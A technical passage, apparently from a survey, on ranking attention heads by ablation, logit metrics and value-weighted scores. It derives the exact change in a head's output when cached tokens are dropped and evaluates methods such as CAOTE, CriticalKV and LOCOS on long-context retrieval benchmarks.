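Taking the absolute value prevents texts where the head helps from cancelling out texts where it hurts, but it also gives harmful heads high scores. Removing heads in this order preserved performance better than removing them in order of their measured individual effects. This may be because the effect of removing one head from an intact model poorly predicts the effect of removing it after many others.

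The estimate can fail badly when the replacement is far from the original output, because a slope describes only small changes. *AtP* (2024) identifies two cases in which the estimate misses components that matter. One is saturated attention, where a head puts nearly all its attention on one token. Suppose that token's weight is 0.999 and an ablation lowers its match score by 10. The slope of the softmax at that point is 0.999 × 0.001, so the gradient estimate of the new weight is about 0.989, but the actual weight is about 0.04. Recomputing the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the later steps corrects this error.

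In the other case, a component helps through one route and hurts through another, so the two estimates almost cancel. Randomly dropping parts of the gradient calculation makes this cancellation less likely to hide the component. Finally, researchers can ablate random groups of the low-scoring components to put a statistical limit on what they have missed.

### Choosing what to measure

Accuracy is a coarse measure for ranking heads, though it is often what people care about most. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small answered none of 200 addition questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on a test of copying repeated words, where an ablation could greatly reduce the probability of the correct answer without changing the model's top answer. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer (the negative of the usual training loss), which could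 still fall in both tests.

Log-probability has limits of its own. It hardly rises once the model is nearly certain, and it doesn't separate a head that favours "John" from one that favours every name. Logit difference deals with both problems by subtracting the raw score of a wrong answer from that of the right one:

$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{John}) - \text{logit}(\text{Mary})$$

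When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust this one most, partly because each head adds to the logits almost directly. It can still mislead in a restoring experiment. The altered model favours the wrong answer, so a change that damages the model further can lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery. Checking the logits of the right and wrong answers separately exposes the mistake.

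Plain probability is a worse choice because adding 2 to the answer's logit might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda also found that measuring probability failed to detect a head known to work against the right answer. In the altered prompts, that answer had a probability of only 0.03, which left almost no room for the head to lower it.

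KL divergence compares the model's whole prediction before and after the ablation. It needs no correct answer and uses more information than a single label, so it gives stable results from fewer texts. But it counts every change as damage, including improvements and changes unrelated to the task.

Some removals improve the model. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025), Lin, Chen and colleagues reduced how much individual heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, attended to the image. Suppressing one head raised average recall in an image search from 79.9 to 81.1. Suppressing all the heads that had looked harmful raised it from 81.1 to 82.6 on a separate test set, so chance in choosing the heads can't explain the whole gain. A ranking by KL divergence would have listed such heads as important.

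For long-context retrieval, a sensible approach is to rank heads by the log-probability of the hidden fact and report task accuracy in the final check.

### A checking protocol

A list of important heads should pass four steps:

1. Rank the heads on one dataset and test them on another.
2. Remove the top *k* heads for several values of *k* and plot the result.
3. Compare each point with random heads drawn from the same layers.
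4. Repeat the test on abilities that should not depend on these heads.

Repeating the ranking on separate data tests whether it depends on the particular sample. Huang's ranking of all 144 heads barely changed between two halves of the copying test (rank correlation 0.974), but both halves contained the same kind of sentence. Michel and colleagues ran a harder test by comparing data from different domains, and found a correlation above 0.5.

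Plotting damage against the number of heads removed is more informative than using a single cut-off because it shows whether the damage is concentrated in a few heads. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) removes the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and then progressively more heads from each ranking. It plots the results alongside those from five random orderings of all the heads.

Random heads should come from the same layers as the selected heads because layers differ in how much damage any removal does. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of reasoning models, removed heads that were concentrated in late layers. For each layer, it removed an equal number of unselected heads as a control. In its largest test, some layers had too few unselected heads, so the control used the lowest-scoring heads in those layers. If 60% of a layer's heads were selected, the control included some of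 those same heads.

Huang drew 1,000 sets of five random heads from the same layers as the top five. On held-out examples, removing one of the top five lowered the log-probability of the answer by an average of 0.412. The average for the random sets was 0.051, and no set's average reached 0.412. This control takes little extra computation because it reuses the scores from removing heads individually, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing all five together.

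*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on counting records scattered through texts of about 10,000 tokens. The researchers chose heads by their attention to the records, then tested the effect of removing them on newly generated texts. Removing these heads when the model gave its answer changed the count by 54.5% of the true number in Qwen3-8B and 24.7% in Gemma-4-E4B. Removing random heads from the same layers changed it by 4.0% and 6.0%, respectively.

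The last step separates heads needed for a task from heads needed for almost everything. Huang measured how much removing heads damaged copying and subtracted the damage to addition. The difference was larger for the top five heads than for random heads, but the evidence was not convincing (*p* = 0.078) and weakened in a larger repeat (*p* = 0.274). The heads clearly mattered for copying, but the experiment could not show that they were specific to it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses a broader test, measuring how well the model still predicts the next token in 10,000 ordinary web documents.

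### The protocol in a multimodal study

*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, published in October 2026, follows most of this protocol with models that process sound and video. The researchers hid a six-digit number in a video, either in speech or on a banner, and asked for it. They ranked the heads by attention and set the top 5% to zero before the output projection. As a control, they removed the same number of other heads from each layer, chosen at random three times. The effect of a set *S* is the extra drop:

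$$E(S) = \bar{r} - t$$

Here *t* is the task score after removing *S*, and $\bar{r}$ is the average score after the random removals. A value of zero means the chosen heads matter no more than their neighbours, and a negative value means they matter less.

With spoken numbers, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave exactly the right answer in 98.3% of held-out tests. Removing random heads lowered this to 96.9%, while removing the chosen heads lowered it to zero, so *E* was 96.9 percentage points. Without their chosen heads, the other three models tested also lost all ability to retrieve spoken numbers, and all four lost most of their ability to retrieve numbers shown on screen.

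The researchers then removed only the heads that ranked in the top 20 for both speech and banners (14 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 10 in SALMONN Pro 4B) and tested the models on eight benchmarks of document reading, visual perception and reasoning. In Qwen, the extra drop in score compared with the controls ranged from 4.0 points on a test of university subjects to 22.3 on MathVista, a visual mathematics test on which the intact model scored 72.5%. In SALMONN, it ranged from 2.2 to 18.8 points. The effect was statistically significant on four benchmarks in each model.

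In a second comparison, heads selected for finding natural images caused a smaller extra drop in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, which makes the finding more persuasive. In one combination their extra drop was −5.2, so removing them did less harm than removing random heads. But the benchmarks all require the model to find evidence in images or documents, so they don't show whether the shared heads also support abilities unrelated to retrieval. A test of general knowledge without images would help settle that.

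### A fairer test of rankings

Testing heads by ablation favours rankings that were made by ablation. If a researcher ranks heads by how much accuracy falls when each one is set to zero, then sets the top heads to zero and measures accuracy again, the test repeats the measurement behind the ranking. A head that looks important only because zeros disrupt later layers can look important both times. Testing on new data doesn't remove this advantage. Replacing the heads' outputs with something other than zeros and using a measure other than accuracy reduces it, but the test still favours rankings based on ablation over those based on attention patterns.

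Li and Janson compared their results with circuits, sets of connected components that earlier researchers had traced by hand. For the sentences about Mary and John, a computer search using optimal ablation found a circuit of the same size as the hand-traced one with 29% less error. With the other replacements, searches found smaller circuits with 84–85% less error. Li and Janson argue that the hand-traced circuit probably contains the important parts and that the other replacements exaggerate its errors. Hand-traced circuits are a useful outside check, but they exist for few tasks, and researchers relied partly on patching to find them.

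The multimodal study also includes a test that is independent of ablation, which uses the attention of 16 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to decide which page of a document answers a question. The chosen heads put a correct page first for 56.45% of questions, compared with 38.00% for random heads. However, the test favours attention scores because it uses attention to do the task.

For an engineer who wants to save memory, the fairest test of the rankings is to make the planned change with each one. The engineer restricts each ranking's lowest-ranked heads to streaming attention, keeps the memory budget the same across rankings, and compares scores on new long-context tasks. Rankings based on dropping tokens may have an advantage in this test, but that is legitimate because the engineer will be dropping tokens too.

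## Calculating how a head's output changes when tokens are dropped

To save memory, engineers usually drop some of the tokens a head can attend to instead of removing the whole head. One ordinary run of the model provides the attention weights and value vectors needed to calculate exactly how this changes the head's output.

### The exact change in one head

Take one head at one position. It gives token *j* the weight $\alpha_j$, and its output before the output projection is $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$. Suppose we drop a set of tokens *D* and keep the rest, *K*. The share of the head's attention on the dropped tokens is

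$$A = \sum_{j \in D} \alpha_j$$

Dropping tokens leaves the query and the remaining keys alone, so the match scores of the kept tokens stay the same. Only the denominator of the softmax shrinks, to $1-A$ times its old size. Every kept weight therefore grows by the same factor:

$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-A}$$

If *A* is 0.6, for example, each kept token gets 2.5 times its old weight.

Next, calculate the average value vector of the kept tokens and of the dropped tokens, using the original attention weights:

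$$\bar v_K = \frac{1}{1-A}\sum_{j \in K}\alpha_j v_j, \qquad \bar v_D = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{j \in D}\alpha_j v_j$$

The original output is a mixture of the two averages, $o = (1-A)\,\bar v_K + A\,\bar v_D$. The new output is simply $\bar v_K$. Subtracting one from the other gives the change:

$$\Delta o = A\,(\bar v_K - \bar v_D)$$

Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025) prove this identity in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* for a head that keeps its *k* most-attended tokens. The steps above don't rely on that condition, so the identity also holds for streaming attention.

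*SpargeAttention2* (2026), a paper on attention that skips some tokens to save computation, splits the same change into two parts. Dropping tokens removes $A\,\bar v_D$ from the output, and rescaling the remaining weights adds $A\,\bar v_K$. The two parts cancel when the averages $\bar v_D$ and $\bar v_K$ are equal.

### Dropping one token

If *D* contains only token *j*, then *A* is $\alpha_j$ and $\bar v_D$ is $v_j$. The kept average is what remains of the output after rescaling, $(o - \alpha_j v_j)/(1-\alpha_j)$. Substituting these into the general formula gives

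$$\Delta o_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(o - v_j)$$

Go and Park use this single-token formula to decide which tokens to keep. The extra division by $1-\alpha_j$ appears because *o* still includes the token being dropped.

The changes from dropping tokens one at a time don't add up to the change from dropping them together. Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.45 and a value of 10, and the remaining 0.1 of the attention falls on tokens with a value of 0. The output is 9. Dropping one of the two lowers it only to 8.2, because the other's weight rises to 0.82. Dropping both lowers it to 0. A score based on dropping one token at a time would be low for both tokens, even though the output depends on having at least one of them. This can happen when a text states the same fact twice.

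### From the head's output to the residual stream

After the output projection, the length of the change is

$$\lVert W_O\,\Delta o \rVert = A\,\lVert W_O(\bar v_K - \bar v_D) \rVert$$

A large difference between the averages therefore has little effect if it lies in a direction that $W_O$ shrinks.

Dropping a token from a KV group produces a different $\Delta o$ for each head in the group, because the heads give the token different weights. The exact effect on the residual stream is the sum of the heads' projected changes, and the length of that sum can't exceed the sum of their lengths. Go and Park score a group's tokens by the sum of the lengths, which takes less computation. Dropping a token with a low score therefore changes the layer's output very little, but the same can be true of a token with a high score, since the heads' changes may point in opposite directions and cancel.

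### Two heads compared

The table applies the formula to two imaginary heads whose value vectors each have two numbers. For simplicity, we assume the output projection leaves lengths unchanged.

| | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on dropped tokens (*A*) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average value of kept tokens | (3, 4) | (2, 0) |
| Average value of dropped tokens | (3, 4) | (2, 10) |
| Output before | (3, 4) | (2, 1) |
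| Output after | (3, 4) | (2, 0) |
| Length of the change | 0 | 1 |

The first head loses most of what it attended to, but its output doesn't change. The second loses a tenth, and its output moves by 1 because the averages are 10 apart. Attention profiling would rank these heads in the wrong order. No other rule based on *A* alone can fix this, because the output can stay the same or change a lot for the same value of *A*.

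The second case can occur without unusually long vectors. In the earlier example, a head gave 0.9 of its attention to a token with a value vector of length 0.01 and the rest to tokens with vectors of length 1. Dropping the second group removes a tenth of the head's attention, but if all the vectors point the same way, it shrinks the output from 0.109 to 0.01, a loss of about nine tenths. FastGen's rule of recovering a fixed share of each head's attention doesn't protect against this.

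### When attention share is a good proxy

The example proves that attention share can mislead, but not that it often does. Tzachristas and colleagues derive limits on the change that help to settle when it is safe to rely on *A*. The first uses the greatest distance between the value vector of any kept token and that of any dropped token:

$$\lVert \Delta o \rVert \le A \cdot \max_{i \in D,\; j \in K} \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert$$

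If no value vector is longer than *C*, the change is at most 2*CA*. The second limit uses the attention-weighted variance of the value vectors, which measures how widely they scatter around the head's output:

$$\lVert \Delta o \rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{A}{1-A}}\;\sqrt{\text{Var}(v)}$$

So a very small share is good evidence that dropping the tokens barely changes the head's output, as long as the bound is also small compared with the head's normal output. A large share is only a reason to investigate further.

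Ranking heads by *A* works when the distance between the kept and dropped averages is similar from head to head. If those distances (measured after the output projection) differ by at most a factor of two, a head whose dropped share *A* is more than twice another's must also have the larger change in output. A head with a share of 0.5 therefore changes more than one with 0.05, but a head with 0.15 doesn't necessarily change more than one with 0.1.

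### Scores that combine weights and values

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the vector length $\alpha_j \lVert W_O v_j \rVert$, which is the size of the change in a head's output when token $j$ is dropped and the other tokens' attention weights are not rescaled. They call this norm-based analysis. In BERT, the transformed vectors $W_O v_j$ were typically between 0.78 and 1.22 times the head's average length, so for most tokens they correct the attention weight only modestly. In one head, however, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

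Norm-based analysis can overrate or underrate a token compared with the exact formula. A token may add a long vector and still be redundant because the kept tokens supply the same vector, as in the first head of the table. An attention sink with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of zero would add nothing to the output, so its norm-based score would be zero. But dropping it would multiply every other weight by ten and make the head's output ten times as long. This is probably part of why Llama-2-13B failed so badly when Xiao, Tian and colleagues removed the first tokens from its cache. Go and Park's score includes this rescaling and tends to rank sinks highly, so they need no special rule to protect sinks.

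Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, use the length of the single-token change, before the output projection, to choose which tokens to evict from a full cache. They added it to three existing methods that choose by attention alone and tested Llama-3.1-8B on LongBench, a collection of 16 long-context tasks. The average score was 49.20 with a full cache. With room for 4,096 tokens, the scores were:

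| Existing method | How it ranks tokens | Attention alone | With CAOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | Attention added up over many steps | 26.37 | 40.42 |
| TOVA | Attention from the latest token | 41.49 | 42.24 |
| SnapKV | Attention from a window of recent tokens | 45.18 | 45.34 |

Value vectors clearly helped H2O but made little difference to the stronger methods. The formula's exactness may not explain the gains. H2O's totals cover many steps, so inserting them into the formula doesn't give the exact change at any one step. A version that needs less computation, which replaces the head's output with the plain average of the cached value vectors, scored 45.75 with SnapKV, better than the full formula. On the needle test, the method lowered the accuracy of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B in four of 12 comparisons, although Goel and colleagues write that it always improves accuracy. They also evicted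 up to 128 tokens at once but scored each as if it were the only one evicted, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

Feng, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *CriticalKV*, consider the whole set of tokens. Finding the set that changes the output least is hard, so they minimise an upper limit on the change. Write $n_j$ for the length of $W_O v_j$, which they measure as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Their limit is equivalent to

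$$\lVert W_O\,\Delta o \rVert \le \sum_{j \in D}\alpha_j n_j + \frac{A}{1-A}\sum_{j \in K}\alpha_j n_j$$

The first term covers the loss of the dropped tokens, and the second covers the rescaling. The limit adds the lengths of the vectors, so it ignores any cancellation between them. If every token in the first head of the table had the same transformed vector, of length 1, the limit would be 1.2, but the true change would be zero.

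The algorithm fills half of the cache with the tokens that have the highest attention and the other half with those that have the highest $\alpha_j n_j$, the norm-based score. The first half is meant to ensure that the head keeps more than 50% of its attention. Below that point, keeping tokens with a high $\alpha_j n_j$ no longer necessarily lowers the limit.

Whether this safeguard helps depends on the model. Feng and colleagues added their algorithm to AdaKV, a method that divides the cache unevenly between heads, and kept 20% of the cache. Mistral-7B scored 41.78 on LongBench with tokens chosen by attention alone and 42.85 with the two-stage algorithm, but only 31.94 with every token chosen by the norm-based score. They attribute the drop to heads that retained too little attention. Sinks may be the cause, since a sink with a short value vector can have a low norm-based score despite a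 very high weight. Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher without the safeguard (44.35 against 43.77).

Feng and colleagues also measured how much each head's output actually changed at the first generated token, using 200 news summarisation examples. Compared with choosing tokens by attention alone, their method reduced the average change in 92% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads and 86% of Mistral-7B's. It also improved task scores. On RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks including several needle tests, Llama-3.1-8B with 40% of the cache scored 67.93 using SnapKV alone and 76.89 using SnapKV with their method, compared with 91.05 with the full cache.

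These experiments show that value vectors help in choosing which tokens a head should keep, but give only indirect evidence about choosing heads. When Go and Park scored heads by the change in their output instead of by their highest attention weight, the results did not improve.

### What happens after the head

The formula is exact for one head whose query, keys and values stay fixed. When heads in several layers drop tokens, the later heads receive altered inputs, so the shares and averages measured in the intact model no longer apply exactly. If the heads drop tokens while the model is reading the prompt, the keys and values that later layers store will differ too.

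Let $x_l$ be the residual stream entering layer *l* of the intact model, $F_l(x_l)$ what that layer adds to it, and $\delta_l$ the deviation accumulated so far. Leaving aside changes at other positions in the text, the deviation passed to the next layer is

$$\delta_{l+1} = \delta_l + \big[F_l(x_l + \delta_l) - F_l(x_l)\big] + \varepsilon_l$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the deviation added by dropping tokens in layer *l*. If only one head loses tokens, $\varepsilon_l$ is zero in every later layer, and the term in square brackets determines whether that head's deviation shrinks or grows.

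A large change in a head's output can have little effect on the model's output. Other heads may cancel it, a backup head may supply the missing information, or the change may lie in a direction that later layers hardly use. Models also normally rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it, so the size of a change matters only relative to the size of the stream. A change of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 10 turns the stream by about 6 degrees, but it turns a stream of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees. Comparing raw deviations between layers can therefore be misleading.

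A small change in one head's output can grow because later heads weight tokens through a softmax. Suppose a later head divides its attention between two names, and the correct name's match score is higher by 1, so that name gets 0.73 of the attention. If the earlier change slightly alters the later head's query and reverses the difference in scores, the correct name's share falls to 0.27 and the head mostly copies the wrong name.

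Goel and colleagues work out how a local change affects the logits in a simplified model with one layer, no rescaling and a linear feed-forward block. In that model, the logit error is a fixed matrix times the local change. They note that errors from several layers compound and that the total is difficult to calculate exactly. In practice, at least some of the local improvement reaches the final layer, where Feng and colleagues found that their method also left a smaller deviation.

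Xiao and colleagues object to identifying heads by attention scores because the scores omit value vectors, the variation of attention between layers and heads, and the effect on the model as a whole. The formula accounts for value vectors. To capture the effect on the whole model, they measure the deviation in the final hidden state (the residual stream after the last layer), which includes everything that later layers do to the change in a head's output.

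Even in the final hidden state, the size of a change doesn't determine how much harm it does. The model converts this state into a logit for every possible next token, and adding the same amount to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. The effect of other changes depends on how close the top logits are. If there are two candidate tokens and the right one leads by 10, cutting the lead by 3 lowers its probability only from 0.99995 to 0.9991. If it leads by 0.1, cutting the lead by 0.2 makes the wrong token more likely. That token then becomes part of the text the model uses at every later step.

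Task scores are even less sensitive, because many different outputs can receive the same score. In *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (2025), a follow-up to CriticalKV, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 49.41 on LongBench when CriticalKV kept 80% of the cache, compared with 49.20 with the full cache. Mistral-7B averaged 47.19, compared with 47.50 with the full cache.

Dropping tokens can even improve a model's score. In Feng and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.86 on LongBench's code tasks with a full cache and 60.05 when SnapKV kept only 20% of it. They suggest that these tasks depend mainly on nearby code, so eviction removes distracting context. Dropping this context could cause a large deviation in the output of a head that attends to it, and at every later stage up to the next-token probabilities, even though the model does better without those tokens.

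## Scoring heads by what they write towards the answer

A head's output can change greatly in some directions without affecting the answer. Logit-contribution scoring (LOCOS), introduced by Gema and colleagues in July 2026, therefore measures only the part of the output that points towards the right answer. Like attention profiling, it scores heads without removing them, but it also uses the value vectors and the output projection.

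### Direct logit attribution

LOCOS builds on direct logit attribution, a common interpretability technique. After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of token *y* is the dot product of its row, $u_y$, with the rescaled stream. The stream is the sum of everything the layers have added to it, so if we ignore the rescaling, the logit is a sum too. The term for a single head is

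$$\text{direct contribution} = u_y \cdot W_O\, o_t$$

The term is positive if the head writes in the direction of $u_y$, negative if it writes against that direction, and zero if it writes at right angles to it.

A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so we can split its contribution to the answer by source token. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) used this split to measure how much each group of tokens contributes through a head. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses it to compare two parts of a prompt.

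Direct attribution can identify what a head does. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applied it to a model that places digits in a grid, and found heads that seemed to lower a digit's logit wherever the digit would repeat in a column or row. Mean ablation supported this. For one such head, the effect on the targeted logits was 1.43, compared with −0.17 in the control.

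### The LOCOS score

LOCOS looks at the steps where the model generates a token *y* of the right answer. At each step, it calculates what every earlier token *j* contributes through the head:

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\,(u_y \cdot W_O v_j)$$

The factor in brackets is what the head would add to the answer's logit if it gave token *j* all its attention. In the "Eiffel Tower" example, this factor is close to zero for the head with a weight of 0.30 and about 16 for the head with a weight of 0.08, so the second head contributes 1.3.

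The method then compares the needle with the rest of the text. Let *P* be the sum of $\phi_j$ over the *n* tokens of the needle and *R* the sum over the other $N-n$ tokens:

$$\text{contrast} = P - \frac{n}{N-n}\,R$$

The fraction scales *R* down to a stretch of text as long as the needle. If a head pushes towards the answer equally from every token, perhaps because the answer is a common word, the two terms cancel. A head's score is its average contrast over all answer tokens, using only tests where the model's answer was at least roughly correct.

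Gema and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers for a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens. The needle contributes 4.7. The rest of the text contributes 58.3, or 0.23 when scaled down to the needle's 12 tokens, so the contrast is 4.47.

This isn't quite what happens when a head loses the needle, because its other attention weights then grow. If *A* is the share of attention on the needle, the formula for dropping tokens gives the exact fall in the head's direct contribution:

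$$P - \frac{A}{1-A}\,R$$

The two expressions agree if the head spreads its attention evenly over the text. In the illustration, one needle token alone has a weight of 0.08, so $A/(1-A)$ is at least 0.087 and the second term is at least 5.1. Removing the needle would therefore slightly raise this head's contribution to the answer, even though the head has a high score. Real heads may behave differently, but anyone planning to remove tokens can calculate the exact expression from the same weights and values.

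### What NoLiMa tests

Gema and colleagues tested LOCOS on NoLiMa, a version of the needle test introduced in *NOLIMA* (2025). Its questions share as few words as possible with the needle. For example, the needle might say that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, while the question asks who has been to Helsinki. The model has to connect the museum with the city, because the needle doesn't contain the word "Helsinki".

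This is harder than ordinary retrieval. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's accuracy on NoLiMa falls from 30.6% with 4,000 tokens of text to 4.0% with 32,000. On a more conventional question-answering task, it falls only from 85.2% to 75.4%.

However, the answer "Yuki" appears in the needle. NoLiMa makes it hard to find the right sentence, but once the model finds it, a head can still copy the name. Gema and colleagues describe their heads as "non-literal" retrieval heads, which combine information instead of copying words. The test can't establish that the heads do this, because a head that attends to "Yuki" and writes "Yuki" also scores on LOCOS.

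### Removing the top-ranked heads

The researchers scored the heads of six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion. The texts were fairly short, at 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The researchers then removed the top-ranked heads and tested each model on 800 other NoLiMa trials.

To remove a head, they replaced its query at every position with its average query from 50 trials. The head keeps its value matrix and output projection but can no longer adjust what it looks for to suit the text. They describe the resulting attention as roughly even, although a fixed query can still favour some keys, such as those of an attention sink. (An appendix on the software says that they set the queries to zero, which would make the attention exactly even.)

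ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1, measured the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401. Removing the top five LOCOS heads lowered this to 0.321, and removing the top 50 lowered it to 0.000. When the 50 heads removed were instead chosen by Wu and colleagues' copy score on ordinary needle tests, the model still scored 0.292. Removing random heads made little difference. In the other models, removing 50 LOCOS heads also brought the score to near zero, except in Qwen3-32B, where it was about 0.1.

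The copy score did even worse when the researchers calculated it on NoLiMa itself. Removing 50 heads chosen this way left a score of 0.337, and removing five slightly improved the model. The highest copy score fell from 0.97 on ordinary needles to 0.03 on NoLiMa. Gema and colleagues conclude that the attended token rarely matches the answer. But if they divided by the needle's length, as Wu and colleagues did, that division explains part of the drop, because a head that perfectly copies a one-token name from a 12-token needle would score only 0.08.

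A ROUGE-L of zero could also mean that the model had stopped producing sensible text. To check, the researchers asked it to match cities with countries, answer 100 popular general-knowledge questions and do simple arithmetic. Accuracy stayed near its original level, so the model still worked on short prompts. These checks can't show whether removing the heads disrupts the processing of long texts more generally.

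Removing the heads also hurt performance on ordinary needle tests in five of the six models, though less than on NoLiMa, so the heads aren't specific to NoLiMa's harder kind of retrieval either. We would expect this if many of them copy words.

### The attention-only control

Unlike the copy score, LOCOS uses value vectors, compares the needle with the rest of the text, doesn't require a head's largest weight to be on the right token, and gets its scores from NoLiMa. To isolate the effect of the value vectors, Gema and colleagues repeated the calculation with the attention weight $\alpha_j$ in place of $\phi_j$ and kept everything else the same.

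On Qwen3-8B, removing 50 heads chosen by this attention-only contrast lowered ROUGE-L to 0.148, compared with 0.292 for heads chosen by the copy score and zero for those chosen by LOCOS. The attention-only contrast therefore keeps about half of LOCOS's advantage over the copy score on this model. The table compares LOCOS with and without the values on the models with reported figures.

| Model | Heads removed | ROUGE-L with LOCOS | ROUGE-L with attention-only contrast |
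|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

A lower score means the ranking found heads the model needs more. LOCOS also did better than the attention-only version on Gemma-3-12B, and about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version did better with both 20 and 50 heads removed. The researchers argue that the values mainly make the method more reliable across models, which is a fair reading of results from six models with one clear exception. A team that can't easily get the projected values could get much of the benefit by replacing the copy score with the attention-only contrast.

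*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) also found no consistently best method when it selected six heads of a classifier by the direction of their output, the size of their output, or both. For one class of examples, removing the heads selected by the combined score did the most damage, lowering the F1 score by 0.014, compared with 0.009 for direction alone. For the other class, the drop was 0.015 for direction alone and 0.009 for the combined score.

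### The circularity objection

LOCOS selects heads that add to the answer's logit. Removing them should lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything, so the ablation test may be partly circular. Gema and colleagues respond by removing the heads with the most negative scores. They argue that these heads also add a lot to the answer's logit, but from tokens outside the needle. Removing up to 50 of them did no more damage than removing random heads.

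This control is weaker than it seems, because a head can also get a negative score by reading the needle and lowering the answer's logit. In a long text, this is a much easier way to get one. With a 12-token needle in 3,000 tokens, a head that contributes nothing from the needle has to contribute 249 from the rest of the text to score −1, while a head that contributes nothing from the rest needs only −1 from the needle. If the lowest-ranked heads mostly lower the answer's logit, we would expect the model to do well without them. A better control would use heads that add just as much to the answer's logit in total but take little of it from the needle.

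Tests on other tasks are better evidence that the heads do more than favour NoLiMa's answers. Removing the 50 heads lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking an object through a story with many distractions. Removing random heads usually changed accuracy by no more than 0.05.

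The advantage over the copy score was less consistent on these tasks. Removing LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of the 12 combinations of six models and two benchmarks. On MuSiQue, removing copy-score heads did more damage in both Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1-32B. On BABILong, removing LOCOS heads lowered accuracy in every model, but removing copy-score heads slightly raised it in three.

### What the direct path leaves out

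Direct logit attribution assumes that a head's output travels unchanged to the end of the model. This ignores the final rescaling, which matters little when ranking heads at a single step because it affects them all in roughly the same way. It also ignores the later layers, where another head may amplify or cancel the output, or a feed-forward block may turn something unrelated to the answer into the answer.

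In the "archive code 7304" example, the model can't find the number without the label that the previous-token head adds. But LOCOS gives this head no credit, because when the model is about to answer, the head attends to the preceding token and takes nothing from the needle.

Direct attribution can also credit a head whose output later heads erase. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a head in the first layer of a small four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in the third layer together removed about 91% of what it had written, but direct attribution still credited the first-layer head with predicting "bottom" after "either on the top or on the". When the researchers fed that head unrelated text, its apparent contribution stayed the same, so it can't have been using the sentence. LOCOS's contrast would cancel a contribution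 that is equally strong from every token, but it would miss a later head erasing information that came from the needle.

Larger models show both kinds of error. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, examined the points where models write a wrong plus or minus sign in a calculation. In Phi-4, one head added 2.89 to the wrong sign's lead in logits on determinant problems, more than any feed-forward layer. Removing the head cut the lead by only 0.46, and that effect vanished when they repeated the test. In Gemma-3-27B, late heads contributed almost nothing directly, but removing one of them lowered the lead by 0.45 on calculus problems and removing another raised it by 0.51. The Phi-4 head may still have written what the attribution detected, since that model spreads the sign over about 15 layers and the other layers could make up for the loss.

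LOCOS also measures only the right answer's logit, so a head that raises every name's logit equally gets full credit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) instead measures a logit difference by projecting each head's output onto the difference between the vectors of two candidate answers. The paper ranks heads by this measure but doesn't assume that it equals the effect of an intervention.

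*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) abandoned a related score while studying how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital summaries. The score measured how closely a head's output pointed towards the average embedding of the correct codes. Every head had a stable alignment with any fixed direction, so the statistical test picked out heads in all 800 trials where there was nothing to find. Two heads recurred across many patients, but they ranked 128th and 364th of 1,600 by their effect on the choice of a code's first letter. LOCOS's contrast should remove much of this kind of bias, as long as the alignment doesn't depend on which token the head reads.

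Gema and colleagues tried to correct for later layers with a tuned lens, a learned linear map that predicts the final logits from the residual stream at a given layer. On Gemma-3-27B, most high-scoring heads were still in layers 35 to 60, but two new ones appeared in layer 11. The corrected ranking closed much of the gap with the attention-only version when many heads were removed, but it was worse than the original LOCOS at picking the first few. The tuned lens is also linear, so it can't reproduce what feed-forward blocks do.

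### Agreement with activation patching

Activation patching includes the effects of later layers. Gema and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on texts without a usable needle, replaced one head's output at a time with its output from the intact text, and measured how much this raised the right answer relative to its strongest competitor. The ten heads with the largest effects included only two of LOCOS's top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

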